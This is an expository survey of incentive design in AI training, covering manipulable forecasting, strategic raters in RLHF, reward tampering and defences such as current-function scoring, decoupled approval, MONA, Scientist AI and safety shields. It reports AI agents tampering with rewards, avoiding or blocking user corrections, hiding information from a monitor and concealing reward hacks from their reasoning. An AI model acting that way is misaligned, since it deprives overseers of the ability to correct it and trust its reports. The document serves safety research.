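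A decision-maker can instead ask what would happen under each possible action. This removes one kind of influence but creates another, because the forecasts now determine the action. In an example by Othman and Sandholm, the first of two actions has a 50% chance of a good outcome and the second has a 25% chance. If a forecaster scored by the logarithmic rule reports honestly, the decision-maker takes the first action and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. The forecaster can raise this to −0.56 by claiming that the first action has only a 20% chance, because the decision-maker then takes the second action, whose outcome is more predictable.

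*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes this incentive by using at least two forecasters and rewarding each with its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering towards a predictable action raises every forecaster's score equally, so no forecaster gains by it. The decision-maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast it receives. If one forecaster reports 20% for the first action and the other honestly reports 50%, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the dishonest forecaster's expected score is 0.22 lower than the other's. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, and all forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions may still be somewhat wrong. The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which would not hold for two models with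 different knowledge. In toy experiments, this kind of training could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

### Raters who exaggerate

Scoring rules work because the developer eventually learns what happened. The developer can't check ratings this way, because only the rater knows which answer they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to score well on the reward model. A rater who wants the language model to behave a certain way may do better by misreporting their preferences.

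An and Du point out that the usual way of fitting a reward model implicitly combines the rankings of raters who disagree by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its rank. Suppose three raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, X, Z. If first, second and third place earn 2, 1 and 0 points, X beats Y by 8 to 7. If the two raters who prefer Y falsely rank X last, X drops to 6 points and Y wins.

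Exaggerating strength of preference works too. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that each rater's value for an answer is a weighted sum of its features. Let Anna care only about brevity and Ben only about humour. The first answer scores 0.50 on both features, and the second scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on humour:

| | First answer | Second answer |
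|---|---|---|
| Anna's true value | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Ben's true value | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Anna's value if she claims to dislike humour | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after her lie | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If Anna and Ben are both honest, a method that maximises the total picks the first answer. If Anna instead claims to dislike humour as much as she likes brevity, the method picks the second answer, which raises her value from 0.50 to 0.75 and lowers Ben's to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie also defeats a method designed to protect the worst-off rater.

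With more raters, one liar can still destroy nearly all the value. In one example, a rater claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, because the answer with that feature is very slightly better for that rater. The example is extreme because the liar can report a preference as strong as all the other raters' true preferences combined.

### The cost of honesty without payments

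Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method for k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that a strategyproof voting rule without randomness either follows one fixed voter or has at most two options it can ever choose. Suppose the rule follows Anna, who values one answer at 1 and another at 0.99, while nine other raters value the first at almost 0 and the second at 0.99. The rule picks the first answer, which has a total value of about 1, instead of the second, which has a total value of 9.9. A rule limited to two fixed options does even worse if everyone dislikes both.

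The printed proof is incomplete for methods that use chance. It assumes that these methods can only mix rules that follow one rater's first choice with rules limited to two options. But a method could also pick a rater at random and toss a coin between that rater's two favourites. This method is strategyproof, and it achieves about half the best value in the example that the proof relies on. It still does badly when each rater has two favourites that nobody else likes and all raters share a third choice that is nearly as good, so the 1/k limit may well hold.

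To avoid the limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer can set each feature of the model's behaviour independently, anywhere within its range. Their method estimates each rater's weight for each feature and takes the median. If three raters' weights on humour are 2, −1 and −3, the median is −1 and the model avoids humour. If the first rater reported 10 instead of 2, the average would rise from −0.67 to 2, but the median would stay at −1. That rater could change the median only by reporting a weight below −1, which would move it further from their true weight of 2.

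This makes honesty exactly optimal if the method knows the reported weights. In practice it has to estimate them from comparisons, and uses cautious estimates to allow for errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rater can then gain at most

constant · κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ is larger when those comparisons reveal little about some of the behaviours the model could end up with. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the possible gain. This is a proved limit, unlike the regret that a search finds in RegretNet, but it depends on the assumptions about features and weights.

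The assumption about features rules out trade-offs. It already fails in Anna and Ben's example, where more brevity means less humour.

The bound on performance has two parts. One shrinks like √(d/k) as the number of raters, k, grows. The other grows like k√(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons from each rater. If the number of raters doubles, each rater must provide about four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant.

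The first part relies on a lemma that the median of many raters' weights approaches their average. That is true if the weights are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 60% of raters have a weight of −1 on humour and 40% have a weight of 3. The average is 0.6, so the model should be as funny as possible, but the median is −1 however many raters there are. The method resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, which can lead to poor results when a minority cares a great deal.

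*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) similarly finds that ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that decides issues separately. A rater who sometimes picks one answer and sometimes the other reveals a strength of preference, and can manipulate the result by changing those frequencies. Raters who always choose the same way on a given comparison can report only which answer they prefer, and in that limit RLHF becomes the strategyproof rule. The difference from that rule shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive.

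### Charging for influence

Auctions avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by using payments. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) applies the idea to several parties who each submit a reward model for fine-tuning a shared language model. The training objective is the weighted sum of the parties' values, minus a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. This is an affine maximizer with the distance as a negative boost. The matching payments charge each party for the value the others lose because of that party.

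In Anna and Ben's example with equal weights and no distance term, Anna pays nothing if she is honest, because Ben gets the answer he would have got without her. If she lies, Ben's answer is worth 0.50 less to him, so she pays 0.50 for an answer worth 0.75 to her. That leaves her with 0.25, compared with 0.50 if she is honest. Ben pays 0.25 even though he is honest, because the first answer is worth 0.25 less to Anna than her favourite.

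Calculating each party's payment takes an extra fine-tuning run to find the best result without that party. The guarantee is exact only if fine-tuning finds the best model. If the result falls short of the maximum by η, a party with weight w may gain up to η/w by lying. Lying may also gain a party at most 2ε on average if noise in the submitted reward models changes that party's value for any model by at most ε.

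Companies that want to influence a shared model might accept such charges, but ordinary raters expect to be paid. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payment schemes are often impractical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older *peer-prediction* methods, which pay people for subjective reports that nobody can check. In the simplest version, two raters earn money when their ratings agree. Raters who expect others to agree with them then benefit from being honest, but a rater who knows that their taste is unusual earns more by reporting the common opinion.

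## Can a training objective take away the reward for tampering?

Raters who exaggerate distort the reward that a system trains on. The system may also be able to distort the reward, by changing the process that computes it instead of doing the task. Researchers call this *reward tampering*.

Suppose an agent, a system that chooses a series of actions, has five steps. It gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends on the task. It can also spend one step, for no reward, rewriting its reward function so that every later step gives a reward of 10, whatever the agent does.

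| Plan | Reward the agent receives | Total under the original function |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task at every step | 5 | 5 |
| Tamper first | 40 | at most 4 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to raise the reward it receives, so it favours tampering, which earns 40, over doing the task, which earns 5. If the original reward function scores every step, tampering wastes one step and leaves four for the task, so an agent that tampers earns at most 4.

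Language models have tampered in experiments, though rarely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that became easier and easier to game. In under 1% of cases, the models then rewrote their own reward functions without having been trained to. The review notes that such a training sequence may not arise naturally.

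### Tracing paths from action to reward

A *causal influence diagram* shows a decision problem as a network. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent the rewards it maximises, and circles represent everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can directly affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

In the five-step example, the agent's action can affect later rewards along paths through the state of the task, as the designer intended, and also along paths through the reward function.

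An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if its action's effect on that variable, considered separately from the action's other effects, changes the agent's total reward. This incentive can exist only if the causal diagram has a path that follows the arrows from the decision, through the variable, to a reward. *Agent Incentives* (2021) completes the proof that any diagram with such a path fits at least one situation where the incentive exists. The proof constructs such a situation by having each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that the reward equals the action.

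A path in the diagram therefore shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, if the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the agent would gain nothing by changing it, but the diagram would look the same.

Strategyproof auctions offer an analogy. In a first-price auction, Anna's bid affects her utility through the price she pays, and offering her a menu that doesn't depend on her bid removes that path. But the auction designer can stop Anna's bid from changing her price, whereas the agent in the five-step example may still be able to rewrite its reward function. The agent's designer removes the path through the reward function only from the objective that training maximises.

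*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can cause an outcome intentionally, as the paper formally defines it, only if the diagram contains the same kind of path that a control incentive requires. Removing the path rules out intentional tampering in this sense, but the agent can still change the variable by accident.

### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a design that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. Write S₂, S₃ and so on for the states that follow the agent's first action, and Θ₁, Θ₂, Θ₃ for the reward functions in force at each step. At the first step, an ordinary agent maximises the expected value of

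R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …

The alternative is to score every future state with the current function:

R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁) + …

The agent acts too late to change Θ₁, so rewriting later functions can't raise these scores directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related 2016 proof that self-modification is harmless when an agent evaluates futures with its current utility function.

Tampering can still be rewarded indirectly, because a later reward function affects the agent's later actions. Suppose the developer realises the task is the wrong one and will install a corrected reward function after step 2. The agent's actions after that are worth nothing under the current function, but the agent can spend one step blocking the correction.

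If the agent takes into account that the new function will guide its later actions, it expects a total of 4 from blocking and 2 from not blocking, so it blocks. If it plans as though it will follow the current function to the end, it expects 4 from blocking and 5 from not blocking, so it has no reason to block.

Everitt and colleagues show that an agent of the second type has no incentive to influence its reward function if two assumptions hold. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the score for a step must depend only on the state at that step. For example, the first assumption fails if others can read the reward function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

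A grid example illustrates the designs. An agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent meets them, and the agent can change it by stepping on certain tiles. An optimal ordinary agent changes the function to reward both objects, then collects both. An agent that plans with its current function and accounts for future changes to it avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans with its current function but ignores future changes accepts the correction and collects diamonds. These are deductions about optimal behaviour, not measurements of trained systems.

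Ignoring future changes to its reward function makes the agent perform worse. It may spend several steps moving rocks into the goal area, then remove them after the reward function is corrected. It also does nothing to protect its reward function from accidental damage.

A different design lets the agent plan for corrections without steering them. The agent maximises the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. This can take a lot of computation, and the agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. The agent may also have an incentive to learn more about what the user wants, which Everitt and colleagues warn could lead it to interrogate the user forcefully.

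Even if the reward function is protected, the agent can still tamper with its inputs. If the agent spends one step putting a fake picture in front of its camera, and the original function then counts ten completed tasks at every step, tampering is again worth 40. Everitt and colleagues discuss calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world rather than the camera image. An agent that knows the picture is fake would then earn nothing from it. This would work only if the reward function interpreted those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations revealed whether the task was done.

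### Asking about one action while taking another

Current-function scoring needs a reward function that the agent can apply to imagined futures. When people provide the feedback, the agent may be able to corrupt it before it reaches the training algorithm. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this case by having a supervisor rate actions for their long-term usefulness. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, draws two actions independently. The agent takes one and the supervisor rates the other, and training then makes the rated action more or less likely.

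Write a for the action taken and k for the action that the supervisor rates. Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the question:

feedback = approval of k + corruption caused by a

Suppose honest work deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives. If the agent currently tampers half the time, the feedback averages:

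| Rated action | True approval | Feedback when the agent takes the rated action | Feedback when the two are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In the last column, both actions gain 5 from the corruption, so work keeps its true lead of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average training update is the same as it would be without corruption. They also prove that a version based on Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, converges to the true differences in approval. That version needs a correction for how often each action is rated, and without the correction the agent can end up tampering.

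The test environment for the method was a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks in that world represents the feedback, so the agent can corrupt the feedback by moving the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback was ever off by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
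| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independent action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval rows use policy gradients, the method used in the exact-update proof. With Q-learning, approving an independent action reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from approval itself, which the agent maximises one step at a time. An agent trained this way has no incentive to look for the blocks, but it moved them when it came across them. Independent ratings reduced tampering to the rate of the agent with secure rewards, which gained nothing by moving the blocks.

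The agent's return was 7% lower than with secure rewards. The disadvantage would likely be greater with human supervisors, because the approval came from a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. A person would have to judge actions without seeing their results, and training took about 100 million steps.

The assumption about corruption is also strong, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. An action might persuade the supervisor to approve of that action in particular. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average rating of tampering is 10p, while work still gets 1. Training favours tampering once p exceeds 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a guarantee may still be possible if such actions are rare enough at every step.

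### Ignoring effects through a protected variable

A designer may not want an agent to use a reward function, a feedback channel or a person's political beliefs as a means to an end. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call such a variable *delicate* when it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate harmfully. Their objective credits an action only for effects that don't pass through the delicate variable. To calculate the objective, the designer chooses a default action, works out what the delicate variable would have been under that action, and evaluates every other action as if the variable had that value. Farquhar et al. prove that this leaves the agent no incentive to control the variable.

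In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. Under the path-specific objective, the agent evaluates the short way as if the person were still there, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long way for 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because the objective only stops it from exploiting its own influence on the person.

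Here the lost 9 is reward that the designer never wanted. But the objective removes the incentive for good influence as well as bad. If the agent could politely ask the person to step aside, it would have no reason to ask, because the objective would evaluate the short way as if the person hadn't moved.

The method depends on knowing what would have happened under the default action. Beyond a single step, the designer can't determine the path-specific effect from experiments alone and needs a simulator or further assumptions. Farquhar and two colleagues suggest simpler approximations, such as freezing the delicate variable at its current value. They show that current-function scoring is the special case where the frozen variable is the reward function, and that decoupled approval fits the same framework.

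Path-specific training is also safe only if side effects on the delicate variable are unlikely to be harmful, a condition called *stability*. In a simulated recommendation system where users grow more interested in whatever topics they see, it slowed the drift in users' preferences with little effect on accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, even when the recommendations were completely random, so removing the incentive to manipulate users can't make a system safe if its ordinary operation changes them.

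### Rewarding one step at a time

An agent often has to set up tampering before it can profit from it. In the five-step example, the first step earns nothing and only the later payments make it worthwhile. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove those later payments from the objective for each action. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise

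reward now + expected later rewards

while MONA maximises

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is a forecast of how useful the action will be, made without observing its consequences. Suppose an overseer expects the agent to do the task in the remaining four steps and so gives an approval of 4. Work then scores 1 + 4 = 5, while tampering scores 0 + 4 = 4, even if the overseer mistakes the tampering for a wasted step.

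Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that a MONA agent has a control incentive over the current state, reward and approval but not over later states and rewards. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action. MONA also does not prevent tricks that earn reward within a single step.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards in each:

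- A language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. Ordinary training led to trivial tests and programs that passed them but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA's programs scored lower on the model's own tests and higher on the separate ones.
- A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The "correct" decision matched the applicant's nationality in every case and their cash flow in 70%. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, which let it do better than seemed possible without that information. The monitor barely reacted, with average penalties below 0.002 out of 1. MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.
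- An agent on a grid earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera saw the box go in. With a long enough planning horizon, the agent blocked the camera with one box and collected the reward twice. With MONA it pushed in one box and stopped.

These settings were designed to reward tampering. In the programming test, the prompt described the model as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. The results show that the planning horizon can determine whether a model games the task or does it, but not how often this would happen in practice.

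The approval must not depend on the results the agent achieves. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing it on the loan decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, this time to the frozen copy. In the five-step example, an overseer who added up the later rewards would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning and give tampering an approval of 40. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the camera result and adds several kinds of learned approval, as a first step towards working out how the protection weakens as approval depends more on outcomes.

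MONA's drawback is that it loses good plans the overseer doesn't understand. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder but proved brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA loses no reward if the approval equals the best achievable future reward. But "reward" here means the reward the agent receives, which in the five-step example is highest after tampering. The theorem is therefore reassuring about performance only where that reward can be trusted, which is where MONA is least needed.

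A compromise is to let the agent count its own rewards for the next few steps and rely on approval after that. In the camera test, a longer horizon usually improved performance, especially when the approval was noisy, but made gaming more likely. A longer horizon can also hurt performance, as in a problem Farquhar and colleagues construct where an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They also can't prove that a MONA agent never carries out a multi-step trick, because it might take the first step by accident. In early 2025 they thought MONA was unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring instead.

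They also tried a series of auctions between two language-model bidders, each of which had the higher spending limit in half the auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the bidders to take turns winning at a very low price, and MONA to prevent this by letting them learn from only one auction at a time. During ordinary training, the bidders experimented with collusion, for example by using an opening bid of 0.0001 to signal a high limit. But under both methods they settled on bidding up to their limits, so the test was inconclusive.

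### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A forecaster scored on what happens after its forecast can gain by changing the outcome, as in the bank-run example. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes to remove this incentive from training altogether. Its design, Scientist AI, trains a predictor to estimate how probable statements are given a fixed set of data. The forecasts that the predictor makes in use do not affect its current training. A record of what happened after a forecast can enter the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary evidence.

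The training data also distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain people's statements instead of imitating their goals. Bengio and colleagues specify what this step must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

The predictor can still forecast the effects of actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), separate software proposes installing a patch, and the predictor estimates the likely consequences. Causing those consequences would not improve the predictor's training score.

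A training objective with no reward for influence could still produce a dangerous predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this. They group all possible predictors by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the factor by which training can raise that share. Then

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

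If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the guarantee depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training favours those errors. The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse by people or the safety of agents that use the predictor.

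When people act on forecasts and several different ones would each come true if published, as with the bank run, someone has to choose which to publish. In Scientist AI, the surrounding software makes this choice, and it must follow written rules that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* points out that this moves the problem of several self-fulfilling answers from the predictor to that software.

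In other cases, no forecast would come true. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* describes a hypothetical government that imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. A high forecast is wrong because distancing then prevents the cases, and a low one is wrong because the government does nothing and the cases occur. Separate forecasts with and without distancing can both be right.

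A predictor of this kind can't act, but it can serve as a safety check on other software that does. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI used this way to filter prompts for a more powerful agent can't reliably block every harmful one. The paper adds that if the predictor were as capable as the agent, it would be unclear why anyone should use the untrusted agent.

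## What happens when AI training penalises manipulation instead?

To remove an incentive from an objective, developers must know exactly which effects to leave out. If they can't specify those effects, they can instead measure the unwanted behaviour and penalise it, as RegretNet does with estimated regret. The standard framework for this is *constrained reinforcement learning*, in which an agent maximises expected reward while keeping an expected cost below a limit d.

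### A price on measured harm

Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this framework to language models. Ordinary RLHF fits one reward model to raters' preferences. Safe RLHF collects separate judgements of which reply is more helpful and which is more harmful, then fits a reward model r to the first and a cost model c to the second. Training maximises

average r − λ · (average c − d)

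and adjusts the multiplier λ as it goes. λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below.

Suppose one reply has a reward of 2.0 and a cost of 0.5, and a more careful reply has a reward of 1.6 and a cost of 0.1. When λ is 0.5, the first reply scores higher, by 1.75 to 1.55 (leaving out d, which is the same for both). When λ is 2, the careful reply scores higher, by 1.4 to 1.0. The multiplier λ therefore sets how heavily harm counts against a reply, and training adjusts λ toward the value at which the model just meets the limit.

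This is essentially RegretNet's loss, with helpfulness in place of revenue and harm in place of estimated regret. The tuning problems are also similar. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns that an agent may violate its constraints during training if λ is too small and learn too slowly if λ starts too large. The multiplier can also oscillate. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) finds that an augmented Lagrangian, the method RegretNet uses, damps these oscillations and reaches the safety limit faster. Adding it to a standard algorithm took no extra time, as training runs took 10.1 seconds with it and 10.5 without. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of a moving multiplier, which can work if a small violation never raises reward by more than the penalty takes away.

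The cost model weakens the comparison with auctions. Any profitable lie that RegretNet's search finds is a real one, because a known formula gives the bidder's gain. A cost model is a trained network, so it can score a harmless reply as harmful or the reverse, and more searching does not correct these errors.

Training can also concentrate these errors. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 typical replies are harmful and the cost model detects 95 of them. If the penalty eliminates those 95, measured harm falls to zero, and the only harm left is the kind the cost model misses. If the five missed replies earn high rewards for helpfulness, further training makes replies like them more common.

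An average limit is also weaker for harm than for regret, because regret can't be negative. If harmless replies can have negative costs, they can offset harmful ones. For example, 90 replies with a cost of −1 and 10 with a cost of 5 have an average cost of −0.4, which satisfies a limit of 0.

Later methods tighten the constraint. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu and colleagues (2025) object that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and they replace the limit with one that holds with a chosen probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.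 But when the costs come from a learned model, a statistical guarantee about them doesn't cover harm that that model scores wrongly.

### Blocking the action

In robotics and simulated driving, researchers can often write down exactly what the agent must not do, such as fly above three metres, and then enforce that limit directly. A *shield* blocks unsafe actions or makes them less likely. A *projection layer* replaces the network's proposed action with the nearest action that meets the constraint.

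A projection has to account for future motion, because a drone just below the ceiling may be moving too fast to stop. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses a backup controller that steers the vehicle into a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it safe. At each moment, the paper's safety layer permits only actions that leave the backup controller able to reach that region safely. If the model of the vehicle's motion is correct and the vehicle starts in a state from which the backup controller can do this, the vehicle stays safe whatever the network's parameters are, just as RochetNet's guarantee holds for any parameters.

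They tested the layer on two tasks that tempt the agent to break the rules. A simulated vehicle follows a path that weaves out of its lane, and a drone flies a loop whose top is above the ceiling. Each method had ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run:

| Method | Safe episodes, vehicle | Sideways error, vehicle | Safe episodes, drone | Position error, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection layer with learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
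| Projection layer with hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Older hard safety filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| High fixed penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Low fixed penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Adjusted multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |

The high penalty produced no violations in 10,000 vehicle episodes, and the drone's worst violation was four millimetres. It also tracked the path much better than the older hard filter, which permits too few actions. The best projection layer had half the penalty's error and remained safe, mainly because its learned backup controller can recover from more states, which lets the network choose from more actions. As with affine maximizers, how much a hard constraint worsens performance depends on how much it excludes.

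The multiplier may have performed poorly partly because of tuning, but *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a similar result. Its agents also choose how long to wait before their next control decision. A hard override gave zero violations by construction, while a Lagrangian penalty on the same safety test left up to 35.4% violations at the best point in training and 59.4% in the final drone controller. On a pendulum, the final rate averaged 43% with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, so the result depended heavily on the training run. The penalised agents also had to make control decisions more often, with average intervals 21–52% shorter.

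Penalties can also meet the constraint but lose reward. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) found that two constrained-optimisation methods, one of them Lagrangian, seemed to learn the safety limit but couldn't maximise reward in every test. Their shielded agent stayed safe during training and testing and got more reward. It learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent in most tasks, and much more slowly in one where few routes were safe.

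A traditional shield needs a complete model of the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) instead train a critic to estimate the chance that a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction, will be safe. The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each manoeuvre by its estimated chance of being safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if the agent would go up 60% of the time and left 40% of the time, and the critic estimates that going up has a 10% chance of being safe and going left a 95% chance, the shielded probabilities are about 14% for up and 86% for left.

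On two simulated city maps, agents trained with this shield committed 83% and 80% fewer violations during training than agents trained with a Lagrangian penalty, and their final performance was similar. When the critic was trained beforehand, violations nearly disappeared. But the agent in the example still takes the dangerous route one time in seven, and a wrong estimate from the critic would make that more likely. A learned shield therefore has the same weakness as the cost model, even though it acts directly on the agent's choices. The tests also assumed correct safety rules and perfect sensors.

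Hard limits usually take more computing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) compares two places to put the projection, which corrects unsafe actions. When it is part of the environment, the agent learns only from what happens after its proposed action is corrected. When it is part of the policy, training also calculates how the correction changes with the proposed action. Putting the projection in the policy took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long in four tasks, while adding a penalty to the environment version took almost no extra time. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports at least a fourfold increase over unprotected training. Yun and colleagues' drone took 12.75 hours to train on one graphics processor, but the finished controller needs 0.62 milliseconds per decision.

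An agent trained with a projection layer may also come to depend on it. When Yun and colleagues removed the layer from the trained drone controller, no episode was safe. Adding the layer only after ordinary training made every episode safe, but tracking was 41–45% worse than when the network was trained with it. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) combines a penalty during training with a projection in use, so that the network learns to avoid violations before the projection has to correct any.

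These experiments support using hard limits where someone can state the limit and predict the effects of actions. The vehicle's state is three numbers and the drone's is ten, but nobody has a comparable formula for a harmful reply or for a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. Restricting replies by projection to those with a low score from the cost model would guarantee the low score, but the replies could still be harmful.

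### When the penalty reached the reasoning

*Reward hacking* means earning reward through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often mentions a shortcut openly. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning.

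Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details of a small training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was not part of any production model. During training, the frequency of terms related to hacking fell by 61%. But solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

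If those solution features track the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell by only about a tenth. In that case, a developer who counted only the words would have seen a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, but not that it caused the 26% rise, which ordinary reward training might have produced anyway.

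A penalty changes whatever lowers the measured quantity, which may not be the behaviour the designer cares about. The same thing happened in the auctions, where RegretFormer's stricter budget mostly removed the lies that its own weak search could find. In both cases the measurement improved far more than the behaviour. No one had to intend this, because training kept the parameter changes that reduced the penalty.

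The two penalties acted on different things. Making a lie unprofitable improves the auction a little, even if more profitable lies remain. The penalty in AI training acted on sentences about a shortcut, which do no harm by themselves. Deleting such a sentence leaves the shortcut in place and removes a way of noticing it.

An auction trained with a regret penalty can also be examined later with a better search, as You and colleagues did with RegretFormer. But penalising a model's reasoning can make that reasoning less informative for every later reader, so developers have to rely more on other evidence, such as the solutions themselves. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

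A model's silence doesn't show that it is hiding something on purpose. *why do models task game* (2026), a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, finds that models often misreport their work with no sign of a plan to deceive. Before writing a false summary, a model may reason only that it is time to summarise.

### Do penalties reduce reward hacking?

Penalties can improve behaviour even when they act on a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) used one language model to read another's reasoning during coding tasks and flag reward hacking. This caught far more reward hacking than monitoring actions and outputs alone, and a weaker model could monitor a stronger one. Including the monitor's verdict in the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents, as long as the optimisation was light.

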